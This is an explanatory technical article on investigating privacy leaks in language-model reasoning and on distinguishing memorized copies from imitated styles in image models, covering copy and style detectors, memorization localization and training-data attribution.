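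Raising the thinking budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens made answers about 10 points more private on average, but the share of reasoning texts containing private details rose by about 12 points. On average, 5.55 per cent of outputs also had some reasoning in the answer.

Green and colleagues tested whether answers depend on details in the reasoning by replacing those details with placeholders before the model answered. Answers became 3 points more private on average but 8 points less useful. Privacy did not change for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, because these models took the details from the prompt. An investigator can make the same edit to the reasoning behind a single leaking reply. Only reading the reasoning is less reliable, because it shows which details the model exposed but not whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) acknowledges this limit.

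*SALT* (2025) reports that steering internal activations also reduced the leaks in three models' reasoning without making the models less useful.

### Signs of a disclosure before the reply begins

Some signs of a leak can be detected before the model writes anything. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added a fixed sentence announcing a disclosure to the end of the prompt and recorded the probability that the model gave each token of that sentence. A small classifier turned these probabilities into a risk score. Across 11 open models, its AUROC was 0.944 to 0.996 on kinds of request it had not seen in training. Steering the model along an internal direction related to leakage changed both the score and how much the model leaked.

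The classifier learned to separate requests designed to elicit protected text from ordinary questions, so a high score can occur even when the model would refuse. The results don't show that the score predicts accidental leaks like those in role-play. The wording of a request can also mislead such a classifier. When Zhang and colleagues used the last 20 tokens of the input instead of the added sentence, the score for Llama 4 Scout was 0.983 on familiar kinds of request but 0.557 on new ones. To predict accidental leaks, an investigator should keep the kind of request the same and label each prompt by how often the model discloses the protected value.

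## Telling a copied image from an imitated style

An investigator can prove that a model leaked a file number by finding the same digits in the prompt and the reply. Pictures rarely match so exactly. A generated picture of a harbour may reproduce an illustrator's painting, repeat only a boat from it, or show a new scene in her style. The investigator has to find out which happened before looking for a cause, because a copy suggests that the model memorized one training image, while a style can come from hundreds of images.

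The same type of prompt can produce either a copied image or an imitated style. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion the titles of paintings by about 20 artists, along with the artists' names. Some outputs closely reproduced the painting, while others shared little with it except the style. When the researchers shortened a prompt for Hokusai's *Great Wave* to only "painting" and "wave", the outputs still had a wave shaped like his.

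### Why "copyrighted style" is misleading

Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* explains that U.S. copyright protects human expression fixed in a particular work, not the ideas behind it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) applies the same principle to AI output, which qualifies for protection only where a human author determined enough of its expressive elements, such as when a human-authored work is still perceptible in the output.

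A habit of using teal shadows and broken ink lines is not a work in this sense, and Somepalli and colleagues note that the law doesn't typically treat similarity of style as infringement. But a picture in an artist's style can also contain a recognisable part of one of the artist's works, so a complaint about style is still a reason to check for copying.

### How a copy detector works

A copy detector turns each image into a vector and compares two images by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. Somepalli and colleagues mainly used a detector called SSCD. Its training makes altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and minimises a contrastive loss. In its basic form this is

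$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between two versions of the same picture, the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest images dominate. The loss falls as versions of one picture move together and different pictures move apart. A crop of a painting should therefore score high against that painting, and another work by the same artist should score low.

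To set a threshold for copying, the investigator needs to know how similar the training images are to each other. Somepalli and colleagues scored each output's similarity to its closest match in the training data, then did the same for each training image and its closest match among the others. A model trained on 300 photographs of faces produced outputs far closer to its training data than the photographs were to each other. For a model trained on the full collection of about 30,000, the two sets of scores largely overlapped.

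The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images from 9,000 captions and compared them with 12 million training images. About 170 outputs, or 1.88 per cent, scored above their similarity threshold of 0.5, and the researchers saw a lot of copying among them.

That figure isn't a count of confirmed copies. In a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, similarity scores stayed below 0.65 and the researchers found no exact copies even among the closest matches. Pictures of theatre curtains or bananas look alike, so a fairly high score can come from a shared subject rather than copying. The search also missed copies, because it covered only the 12 million images, less than 0.6 per cent of the training data. For example, Stable Diffusion reproduced Munch's *The Scream* from a part of the data the researchers hadn't searched.

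### Whole copies and partial copies

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a much stricter definition, under which an output had to be nearly identical to a whole training image. A recognisable new photograph of Barack Obama did not count. They measured the distance between images $a$ and $b$, each with $d$ pixel values, as

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

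Two unrelated pictures with the same grey background can be close by this measure. The researchers therefore divided each picture into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between tiles in the same position. If 15 pairs of tiles are identical and the last pair differs by 0.4, the distance over the whole picture is 0.1, but the largest tile distance is 0.4.

Researchers tested the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images in Stable Diffusion, generating 500 outputs for each. They flagged a caption if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, since a model that composes a new picture rarely produces the same one from different starting noise. From Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen together, they recovered over a hundred near-identical copies of training images. This is well under one for every thousand captions tested, even though they had chosen the images most likely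 to be memorized. They also recovered 1,280 images from models trained on CIFAR-10, about 2.6 per cent of its 50,000 small training images, according to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026).

These rates and the 1.88 per cent measure different things. Somepalli and colleagues counted an output as a copy if it contained just one object from a training image, whereas an output fails Nasr and colleagues' test if a single tile has changed. When Somepalli and colleagues added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt, about 20 per cent of outputs showed the same sofa from the training data with different art on the wall. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, calls such largely intact copies "template verbatims" and found them even in newer systems trained on deduplicated data. To identify them, an investigator has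 to retrieve the likely source and mask the part that changes.

Comparing whole-image vectors can also miss partial copies. Suppose an output combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another. It should be close to both photographs, but distances obey the triangle inequality:

$$d(\text{car}, \text{tree}) \leq d(\text{output}, \text{car}) + d(\text{output}, \text{tree})$$

If both distances on the right are small, the two unrelated photographs must also be close to each other, so a detector that keeps unrelated photographs apart can't place the output near both. Somepalli and colleagues split each vector into chunks, compared matching chunks and kept the highest similarity. This finds more partial copies, but also more pictures that only show similar things. An investigator should therefore compare the output and its supposed source side by side before calling it a copy.

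### How a style descriptor works

Unlike a copy detector, a style descriptor should treat two different paintings by the same artist as similar. The most widely used descriptor is CSD, from *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). It was trained with a contrastive loss similar to a copy detector's, but on pairs of pictures that share a style tag, such as an artist's name or a movement. The training set had 511,921 images and 3,840 tags. The training also matched flipped, resized or rotated versions of the same picture, but left out blurring and colour changes because these would alter the style.

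The network is meant to ignore what a picture shows. Flipping a picture of a harbour doesn't change its subject, so only the tags train the network to ignore the subject, and only if the artist painted varied subjects. If nearly all of an artist's works show Paris streets, the network can also lower its loss by recognising Paris streets.

On WikiArt, a collection covering 1,119 artists, CSD's closest match was by the right artist 64.6 per cent of the time, against 0.09 per cent by chance. Many of its errors were between artists of the same movement. It repeatedly confused Claude Monet, Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who all painted many landscapes.

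The researchers scored imitations by averaging the vectors of an artist's paintings into a prototype and comparing Stable Diffusion 2.1's outputs with it. After inspecting outputs for 96 artists, they hypothesized that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. Style is also hard to judge by eye. In their survey, 30 untrained people were worse at matching works by the same artist than every network tested except SSCD, the copy detector.

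### When a shared subject looks like a shared style

Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested CSD on 1,799 real works by 91 artists. For each artist $k$, he calculated

$$g_k = w_k - c_k$$

where $w_k$ is the median similarity among the artist's own works and $c_k$ is the highest median similarity between those works and any other artist's. A negative gap means that the artist's works are typically closer to someone else's than to each other.

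The gap was negative for 23 of the 91 artists. Isaac Levitan's works, for example, had a median similarity of 0.289 to each other and 0.319 to Ivan Shishkin's. Both men painted Russian forests, often from ground level with a low horizon. A generated forest that scores 0.30 against Levitan's works could therefore imitate either painter, or only share their subject. Most of these gaps are small, and only two of the 23 stayed clearly below zero when Frochte resampled the works. The number of negative gaps was stable, so the problem is real, but it is uncertain which artists it affects.

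The 0.5 and 0.8 thresholds don't apply to these scores, because comparing a picture with a prototype gives a higher number than comparing it with individual works. If an artist's works have an average similarity of $w$ to each other, their average vector has a length of about $\sqrt{w}$, so an average score of $s$ against the individual works becomes about $s/\sqrt{w}$ against the prototype. A typical Levitan painting, which averages 0.29 against his other works, would score roughly 0.54 against his prototype, barely above the 0.5 threshold below which his style is supposed to be absent.

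Some works also score high against almost everything. Francisco Goya's were the closest match for several other artists. A correction called CSLS subtracts each picture's average similarity to its nearest neighbours:

$$\text{CSLS}(x, A) = 2s(x, A) - r(x) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} r(a)$$

Here $s(x, A)$ is the average similarity between picture $x$ and the artist's works $A$, and $r$ is a picture's average similarity to its neighbours. With scores averaged over an artist's works, CSLS cut the number of negative gaps from 15 to 4.

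The correction helped less with generated pictures. Frochte fine-tuned the image model FLUX.1-dev on Levitan's paintings. Only 5 of its 60 outputs scored closer to Levitan than to Shishkin, and CSLS raised that to only 6. When he fine-tuned the model on Shishkin, all 63 outputs scored closer to Shishkin. The scores alone can't rule out that some of the Levitan outputs were poor imitations. But an investigator relying on them would conclude that a model trained on Levitan was imitating Shishkin.

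### Identifying the artist named in a prompt

Sometimes the investigator has only the picture and wants to know whether the user named a particular artist in the prompt. Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1.95 million images for this task in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*. They inserted 110 artists' names into the same prompts so that a picture's subject could not reveal the artist. Simple prompts had the form "A picture of the ocean in the style of [artist]", and complex ones came from real users and often asked for other effects too.

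The researchers trained a classifier on generated images in the styles of 100 artists and held out the other ten artists. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, followed by CSD's. CSD wasn't trained on generated images, but picked the artist by finding the most similar image in a labelled set of such images. Chance is 1 per cent for the 100 artists and 10 per cent for the ten held-out ones, so accuracies for the two groups aren't directly comparable.

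| Image model and prompt | 100 artists seen in training | 10 held-out artists |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, simple | 74.9 / 66.4 | 75.5 / 84.6 |
| SDXL, complex | 40.3 / 30.1 | 57.7 / 44.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, simple | 63.0 / 61.3 | 53.8 / 66.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, complex | 40.5 / 32.1 | 43.8 / 34.6 |
| PixArt-Σ, simple | 40.8 / 38.0 | 23.8 / 35.3 |
| PixArt-Σ, complex | 12.6 / 9.4 | 14.9 / 8.8 |

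The trained classifier did better on artists it had seen, while CSD did better on held-out artists when the prompt was simple and the style therefore more visible. On images PixArt-Σ generated from complex prompts, CSD did no better than chance on held-out artists. For both methods, accuracy on an image model's output rose only once the training or reference images included some from that model. Adding images from other models didn't help.

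Success at this task doesn't show that the picture resembles the artist's work. For images that SDXL generated from simple prompts, CSD identified 66.4 per cent of the seen artists when it compared each image with other generated images, but only 31.9 per cent when it compared each image with the artists' real works. An artist's name evidently affects SDXL's pictures consistently, but the resulting style can differ a good deal from the artist's own.

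### When a model hardly responds to a name

Su and colleagues wanted to include the newer models Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev but left them out because adding an artist's name to the prompt often had little or no effect on the image. Even with simple prompts, the models usually produced much the same photorealistic image with or without the name.

The effect depends on the artist. Frochte gave FLUX.1-dev the names of 15 artists and checked which of the 91 artists in his collection each output matched best. The named artist was the best match in 56 per cent of outputs for Tōshūsai Sharaku, a Japanese printmaker, and 53 per cent for Georges de La Tour, but under 3 per cent for Van Gogh, Monet and Levitan. Levitan's low rate may be partly due to CSD, which does not reliably distinguish even his real paintings from Shishkin's.

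A model may have learned an artist's style even if it responds weakly to the artist's name. The model learns what a name means from captions, so if the developer removed artists' names from the captions but kept the pictures, it could learn the style without linking it to the name. The text encoder may also represent a rare name poorly. In either case, a user could still get the style by describing it, as Su and colleagues point out.

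Somepalli and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion. Version 1.4 imitated the illustrator Greg Rutkowski when given his name, but version 2.1 did not, and they cite a news report that the developer had excluded his work from the training data. They suggest that the developer also excluded the work of five other artists whose names had lost their effect, or removed their styles after training. They overlooked the possibility that the names lost their effect because version 2.1 has a different text encoder, in which case the pictures could still have been in the data. Finding out where an image model stores a style requires access to its internals.

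### A worked comparison

Suppose an illustrator suspects that an image model imitates her. The investigator asks for a harbour at dusk in three ways: with no mention of style, with her name, and with a description of her manner ("muted teal and ochre, thin broken ink lines, flat shadows"). Each prompt runs with the same 20 random seeds. The investigator compares the outputs with her works and with those of a similar illustrator, using CSD, and also searches the available training images for copies. All the scores are invented:

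| Prompt | Average CSD score, her works | Average CSD score, similar illustrator | Highest copy-detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour only | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Harbour and her name | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Harbour and description | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Before reading the table, the investigator checks that CSD can tell the two illustrators apart. Her works average 0.45 with each other and 0.34 with the other illustrator's, so it can. The effect specific to her is the rise in her score minus the rise in the other illustrator's:

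$$E_p = [s_p(A) - s_0(A)] - [s_p(B) - s_0(B)]$$

where $s_p(A)$ is the average score of prompt $p$ against her works, $B$ is the similar illustrator and $0$ is the prompt without any style. For her name, $E$ is $0.02 - 0.02 = 0$. For the description, it is $0.21 - 0.10 = 0.11$.

The model can therefore draw in something close to her manner, but her name doesn't call it up. The copy-detection scores are far below 0.5, so there is no sign that it reproduced any picture in the search. It may have learned the manner from her work or from other illustrators who draw like her, and telling these apart requires attribution to training images. Other results would have had other implications:

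| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| High copy-detection score with any prompt | A possible copy, whole or partial, to check by eye |
| Her name raises her score much more than the other illustrator's | The name calls up something specific to her |
| Her name raises both scores about equally | The name calls up a shared tradition or a typical subject |
| Neither the name nor the description has much effect | Inconclusive, because the description may be poor |
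| Both scores are high even for the plain prompt | The subject or the model's usual look explains the scores |

The investigator should repeat the test with subjects the illustrator never draws. If her score rises only for harbours, CSD may be responding to the boats. But a failure on unfamiliar subjects is weaker evidence, because some styles transfer less well to new subjects. When Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for dogs in the styles of artists it imitated well, the scores tended to fall further for artists whose works were more alike. So an illustrator who draws only harbours could get a low score for a dog even from a model that imitates her harbours well.

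## Finding where an image model holds a style or a memorized picture

An artist's name in a prompt may have little effect on the picture because the text encoder represents it almost the same way as other names, or because the denoiser can't draw in the artist's style. An investigator with open weights can test both parts. Memorized pictures raise a similar problem, because the part of the network that responds to a picture's caption may not be the part that holds the picture.

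### Text encoder or denoiser

In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, and users soon noticed that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer reproduced his style. Some suspected that the company had removed artists' work from the training data. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) reports that the company announced a filter for adult images in its press release but did not comment directly on artists. Emad Mostaque, who ran the company at the time, denied removing artists' work. According to The Decoder, he said the change occurred because Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's text encoder, CLIP, with LAION's OpenCLIP. His account contradicts the news report that Somepalli and colleagues cited, according to which the developer had excluded Rutkowski's work.

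Mostaque's explanation is plausible. Both encoders learned by matching pictures with captions, but from different collections, so OpenAI's may have learned a distinctive vector for Rutkowski's name while LAION's did not. The release doesn't confirm this, because the denoiser changed along with the encoder. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes new image models trained with OpenCLIP.

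Version 2.1 came out a few weeks later with the same encoder. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it "brings back many of the old prompts" thanks to more data, more training and less restrictive filtering. The new encoder therefore can't be the only reason prompts stopped working in 2.0. It is unclear whether the restored prompts included any artists' names, but Somepalli and colleagues found that Rutkowski's name still had no effect in 2.1. That result fits Mostaque's explanation and a training set without Rutkowski's pictures equally well.

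A fair test would require training four models, one for each combination of encoder (CLIP or OpenCLIP) and training data (with or without Rutkowski's pictures). Mostaque would be right if, in the models trained on the pictures, Rutkowski's name produced his style with CLIP but not with OpenCLIP. Putting the old encoder back into version 2.0 would not settle the question, because a denoiser trained on one encoder's vectors doesn't work with another's, and in this case the vectors also differ in length.

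A test that takes less compute bypasses the text encoder and searches directly for vectors that make the trained denoiser draw in the style. If a short search succeeds, the denoiser can draw the style and the problem lies with the name. Success after a long search proves little, because a long search can force a denoiser to produce pictures it never memorized.

### Tracing a style through the network

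In 2023 Basu and colleagues adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. They corrupted the words for an attribute such as a style, then restored parts of the network to see which ones brought the attribute back. In the text encoder, only the first attention layer at the last token of the relevant phrase had this effect. In the denoiser, the effect was spread over many components, which differed between attributes.

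A year later Basu and colleagues reported that this tracing failed to find a clear location in newer models such as SDXL. So they gave a changed prompt to some of the denoiser's cross-attention layers and the original prompt to the rest, and found that a small fraction of the layers controlled style.

These experiments show where information about the style enters the denoiser from the prompt, which may not be where the denoiser holds the style. The prompt reaches the denoiser mainly through cross-attention, although SDXL also feeds in a summary of the prompt by another route. A test that changes the prompt will therefore tend to point to cross-attention layers, even if the brushwork depends on later layers.

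Sparse autoencoders allow a finer search than testing whole layers. In 2025 Cywiński and Deja used them in SAeUron, a method that finds and blocks features in a denoiser's activations that correspond to a style or an object. If blocking a feature removes a style when the prompt names the artist, the investigator should also try a prompt that describes the style without the name. If the model still produces the style, the feature is tied more closely to the artist's name than to the style itself.

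### Why a model memorizes a particular picture

Pictures that an image model copies usually appeared repeatedly in its training. *TACO* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) summarizes two causes of copying from earlier research. Repeated pictures carry more weight in training, and a specific caption ties a picture to the words that can retrieve it.

Exact copies are much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data, according to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026). Deduplication helps less with template copies, in which part of the picture stays the same and the rest varies. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that about 85 per cent of the known memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion 2 begin with "Shaw Floors", the name of a flooring brand. Product pictures that share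 a layout and most of a caption can probably act like copies of one picture even though no two files are identical, so a search for exact duplicates would miss them.

Changing the caption shows how much a copied image depends on the caption's wording. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding random tokens to the prompt lowered the average copy-detection score from 0.875 to 0.328 for exact copies, but only from 0.776 to 0.617 for template copies. Template copies therefore depend less on the precise words.

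Newer models seem to copy less, but the evidence is limited. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, ran 500 captions known to trigger copying in older models on Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoiser is a transformer. Only 32 scored above 0.30. Because those captions came from tests on older models, Stable Diffusion 3 may have memorized other pictures that nobody has looked for.

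### The gap between prompted and unprompted predictions

At each sampling step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)]$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished image, and $s$, often 7.5, sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. In 2024 Wen and colleagues found that the difference in brackets is unusually large for memorized prompts. A memorized caption pulls the image towards a single picture, while an ordinary prompt leaves many possible. The measure needs no training images, so an investigator can use it even when the developer keeps the data secret.

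Kim and Lee squared this gap at the last sampling step and averaged it over the image and four random seeds. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, their measure had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 98 per cent of memorized prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Lian and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 34 per cent with Wen and colleagues' version, so detection depends on how the gap is measured.

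Both tests probably overstate how well the method works. The memorized prompts were captions from the training data, while the others came mostly from different collections or from GPT-4. A flooring advertisement, for example, differs from a sentence by GPT-4 in many ways besides memorization. Training captions whose pictures the model has not memorized would be a fairer control.

### Concentrated cross-attention

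Memorized prompts also change how the denoiser distributes attention over the prompt's tokens. For exact copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhao and colleagues found that the end-of-prompt marker received far more attention than usual throughout sampling. Several other tokens also stood out, some even more than the end marker. For template copies in version 2.0, the end marker instead received less attention than usual in the early steps.

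Since no fixed rule fits both kinds of copy, the researchers looked for outliers in each prompt. With $M_i$ as the most attention that any part of the image gives to token $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of these values over the prompt, they computed

$$Z_i = \frac{M_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and flagged tokens with scores above a threshold such as 3. They then weakened the attention to the flagged tokens and measured copying again. The table compares this with an earlier method by Ren and colleagues, which always suppresses the end marker and the padding after it:

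| Average copy-detection score | No change | End marker and padding suppressed | Flagged tokens weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies, version 1.4 | 0.875 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Template copies, version 1.4 | 0.776 | 0.602 | 0.530 |
| Template copies, version 2.0 | 0.735 | 0.356 | 0.193 |

The flagged tokens clearly help cause copying, especially exact copying. But the pictures also matched their prompts less well after these tokens were weakened, so part of the drop in copying may come from weakening the prompt in general. Weakening the same number of random tokens would show how much.

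### Curvature that marks the copied region

Kim and Lee used curvature to find which part of a picture a model copied. Curvature here measures how sharply the probability of an image falls when one position in it changes, whereas the curvature that Merullo and colleagues used to separate memorized text concerned changes in the weights. For a value that follows a bell curve with variance $v$, the curvature is $1/v$. Suppose a model always draws the same sofa but varies the art above it. A position on the sofa might have a variance of 0.01 and a curvature of 100, while one in the art might have a variance of 4 and a curvature of 0.25.

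High curvature alone is not enough, since a prompt that asks for a black background also produces positions that never vary. Kim and Lee therefore subtracted the curvature the model has without a prompt. With $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives of the log probability, their measure is

$$\Delta h = \text{diag}(-H(x_t, c)) - \text{diag}(-H(x_t))$$

They compared the resulting maps with masks of the regions that stay the same across near-duplicate training images. The overlap score is the area that map and mask share, divided by the area that either covers:

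| Method, template copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Overlap with the copied region |
|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 0.560 |
| Curvature alone | 0.586 |
| Earlier method based on cross-attention | 0.751 |
| Squared gap between predictions | 0.830 |
| Curvature difference | 0.899 |

Curvature alone does little better than marking the whole image, so the subtraction matters a lot. The researchers chose each method's best cut-off using the same images they scored, which makes all the maps look somewhat better than they would on new images.

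The last two rows are closely related. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x) = \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c)$$

The gap between the two predictions is proportional to the first derivative of this expression with respect to the image, and $\Delta h$ is the negative of the second derivative. A standard identity in statistics makes the square of the first derivative equal to the negative of the second derivative, on average over the prompts that could describe the image. An investigator who finds both a large gap and a large curvature difference has therefore measured the same evidence in two ways.

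Gu and colleagues found that the curvature of copied regions grows towards the end of sampling and stays in the same places over the last two steps. Their maps, which combine those steps, reached an overlap of 0.942, compared with 0.907 for Kim and Lee's measure on the same test. The last step alone gave 0.936, so most of the gain must come from changes other than combining the steps, such as a different way of estimating the curvature.

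These maps can't detect an imitated style. Kim and Lee point out that pictures in one style vary all over the image, so no region has unusually high curvature. The maps also show where the copy is in the picture, not where the network stores it.

### The neurons that NeMo found

NeMo, a method from 2024, looks for the neurons that store a memorized picture. It searches the value layers of the denoiser's cross-attention for neurons that activate unusually strongly on a memorized caption, then tests them one at a time and keeps those that affect copying. Switching off these few neurons usually stops the model from copying the picture. A related 2024 method, built on a pruning technique called Wanda, removes individual weights from the denoiser's feed-forward layers.

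Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether the pictures were really gone. Five of the six researchers had developed NeMo. Their method, DoRI, leaves the pruned weights alone and adjusts the encoded caption in up to 50 small steps, each of which makes the denoiser better at reconstructing the target picture. It needs both the weights and the picture, so it can check for a suspected copy but can't discover an unknown one. They counted a picture as copied if at least one of ten outputs had a copy-detection score above 0.7:

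| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Copied with the original caption | Copied after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized pictures, no pruning | 98% | Not needed |
| Memorized pictures, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorized pictures, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Pictures the model had not memorized | 0% | 0% |

The last row is essential because an encoded prompt in this model has about 59,000 numbers, more than the 16,384 in the compressed image, so a search could in principle supply the picture through the prompt. The search did not do this within 50 steps, and it took more than 500 to reliably force an arbitrary picture. After NeMo's pruning, a single step brought back 73 per cent of the memorized pictures. Pruning had stopped the captions from producing these pictures but had not removed the pictures from the weights. Version 2.0 gave similar results.

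### Whether memorization is spread out

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and call the locality of memorization an illusion. They searched from 100 random starting points for embeddings (encoded prompts) that trigger a copy of one picture, and every search succeeded. The successful embeddings were even farther apart than the starting points. This is weaker evidence against locality than it seems, because very different embeddings could trigger the same small mechanism. If the copy depends on only a few of an embedding's 59,000 numbers, the search has to set only those few correctly and can leave the rest scattered.

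They also compared activations. With the same starting noise, activations for embeddings that produced the same picture differed about as much as activations for captions of different memorized pictures. This is almost inevitable in the layers NeMo searches, because a value layer multiplies the encoded prompt by a fixed matrix, so different embeddings give different activations there whatever picture results. Activations in the rest of the denoiser varied similarly, which is harder to dismiss. But the comparison used the first sampling step, when the image is still almost pure noise.

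Next they checked whether the pruning methods pick the same weights for different embeddings of one picture. Wanda's overlap was below 0.6 in most layers, while NeMo's was above 0.8 in every layer but the first, where it was about 0.6. NeMo's figures are inflated because a layer in which it picks nothing counts as perfect agreement, and it picked nothing in three of the seven layers. Each method's picks overlapped about as much for captions of different pictures, so the weights don't seem to be specific to one picture.

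The evidence from repeated pruning is more convincing. The researchers ran NeMo again on the new embeddings and removed more neurons each time, but the model could still produce the pictures. Using Wanda to remove 10 per cent of the weights, instead of 1 per cent, stopped this but badly damaged the model's other pictures. The researchers succeeded by fine-tuning the whole denoiser to respond to the embeddings with similar but different images. Afterwards the search recovered only 2 per cent of the pictures, and image quality did not suffer.

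Fine-tuning changed all the weights, but perhaps only some of the changes mattered, so its success doesn't show that the pictures were stored throughout the model. Restoring one group of weights at a time to its old values would show which groups bring the copies back. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that their study of the weights covers only the layers that NeMo and Wanda act on. Memorization could still be localized in other layers, such as self-attention, though they cite evidence that pruning convolutional layers does little to prevent copying.

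### A few attention heads

Lian and colleagues argue for locality again, this time in attention heads. For each cross-attention head, they compared the attention map with the prompt, $A^c$, to the map without it, $A^u$:

$$S = 1 - \cos(A^c, A^u)$$

For memorized captions, a few heads had unusually high scores, mainly in the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers. Switching off the three highest-scoring heads in each of those layers greatly reduced copying, while switching off the three lowest had almost no effect. Switching off three random heads reduced copying moderately, which may be because each layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser has eight heads, so a random three include on average about one of the top three.

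Copying also depends on layers after the first four. Over all 500 captions, a milder form of suppression in the first four layers lowered the average copy-detection score from 0.512 to 0.158. Applying it only to the other 12 layers lowered the score to 0.218, but the pictures then matched their prompts much less well. The early heads are therefore the better place to intervene.

Lian and colleagues also report that their heads contain 61.4 per cent of the neurons NeMo picks, or 77.1 per cent in the first four layers. They give no chance level, but their method selects three of the eight heads by default, so random heads would contain 37.5 per cent of the neurons on average. The overlap in the early layers is about twice the chance level, so the two methods find related parts of the network.

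This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods search cross-attention for an unusual response to the same caption. A stricter baseline would count how many of NeMo's neurons lie in the heads selected for a different memorized caption. If that share were also about 77 per cent, the heads would be responding strongly to memorized captions in general. This is a real possibility, because Kowalczuk and colleagues found similar overlaps for one picture and for different pictures.

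### A deleted picture or a blocked route

Suppressing heads during generation leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't delete a picture. It could still reliably block the picture if every route to it passed through those heads. Lian and colleagues did not run DoRI's search against their method, so it is still unknown whether the block is reliable.

An investigator could run that test in two ways. The first version keeps the heads chosen for the original caption switched off throughout the search. If the picture returns, the model can produce it without those heads. The second version selects heads again for each new embedding, as the method would in normal use. If the picture returned in the first version but not in the second, that would mean different embeddings use different heads, but the method can find them each time.

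Counting the search steps needed to recover a picture is more informative than checking only whether it can be recovered. A picture that returns after one step, as most did after NeMo, is still in the weights. If an edited model needs as many steps to produce a memorized picture as to produce comparable pictures from outside its training data, the edit has probably removed what the model had stored about the memorized picture.

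Styles need the same check. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried two methods designed to erase concepts such as styles and types of object, and the search still recovered 97 to 98 per cent of the memorized pictures. That result doesn't show how well the methods erase a style. An investigator could test this by searching for embeddings that bring an erased style back, then comparing the number of search steps needed with the number needed to reproduce the style of an artist whose work was never in the training data.

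## Attributing a generated style to an artist's training images

A denoiser that can draw in an illustrator's style may have learned it from other artists' images. To find out, an investigator has to link the style to particular training images. Most training-data attribution methods score one example at a time. This suits a copied picture but not a style, because the model can learn much the same thing about a style from many pictures.

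Measuring the effect of each picture separately can understate an artist's total influence on a model, as an invented formula shows. Suppose a model trained on $n$ of an artist's pictures imitates her style with a score of $n/(n+100)$, where 1 is perfect. With 400 pictures, the score is 0.8. Leaving out any one of them lowers it by only 0.0004, which the random differences between training runs would hide. These 400 individual effects add up to 0.16, but leaving out all 400 pictures would lower the score by 0.8.

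### Leaving out all of an artist's images

Group attribution measures how an output would change if all of an artist's images had been absent from training. If $\phi$ measures how well a model explains a picture, $\theta$ is the model trained on everything and $\theta_{-k}$ is the model trained without group $k$, the group's score is

$$G_k = \phi(\theta) - \phi(\theta_{-k})$$

A positive score means that the artist's images helped the model produce the picture.

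Similar artists can hide each other's contribution. Suppose A and B both draw in muted teal with broken ink lines, while C has a different manner but often paints boats. A model produces a harbour in muted teal, and retraining gives these invented scores:

| Images left out | Score of the picture | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | |
| A's | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| B's | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| C's | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| A's and B's | 4.0 | 6.0 |

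Removing one artist at a time from the training data makes artist C look most important, because the model can still learn the style that A and B share from whichever of them remains. Only removing A and B together shows how much the generated picture depends on that style.

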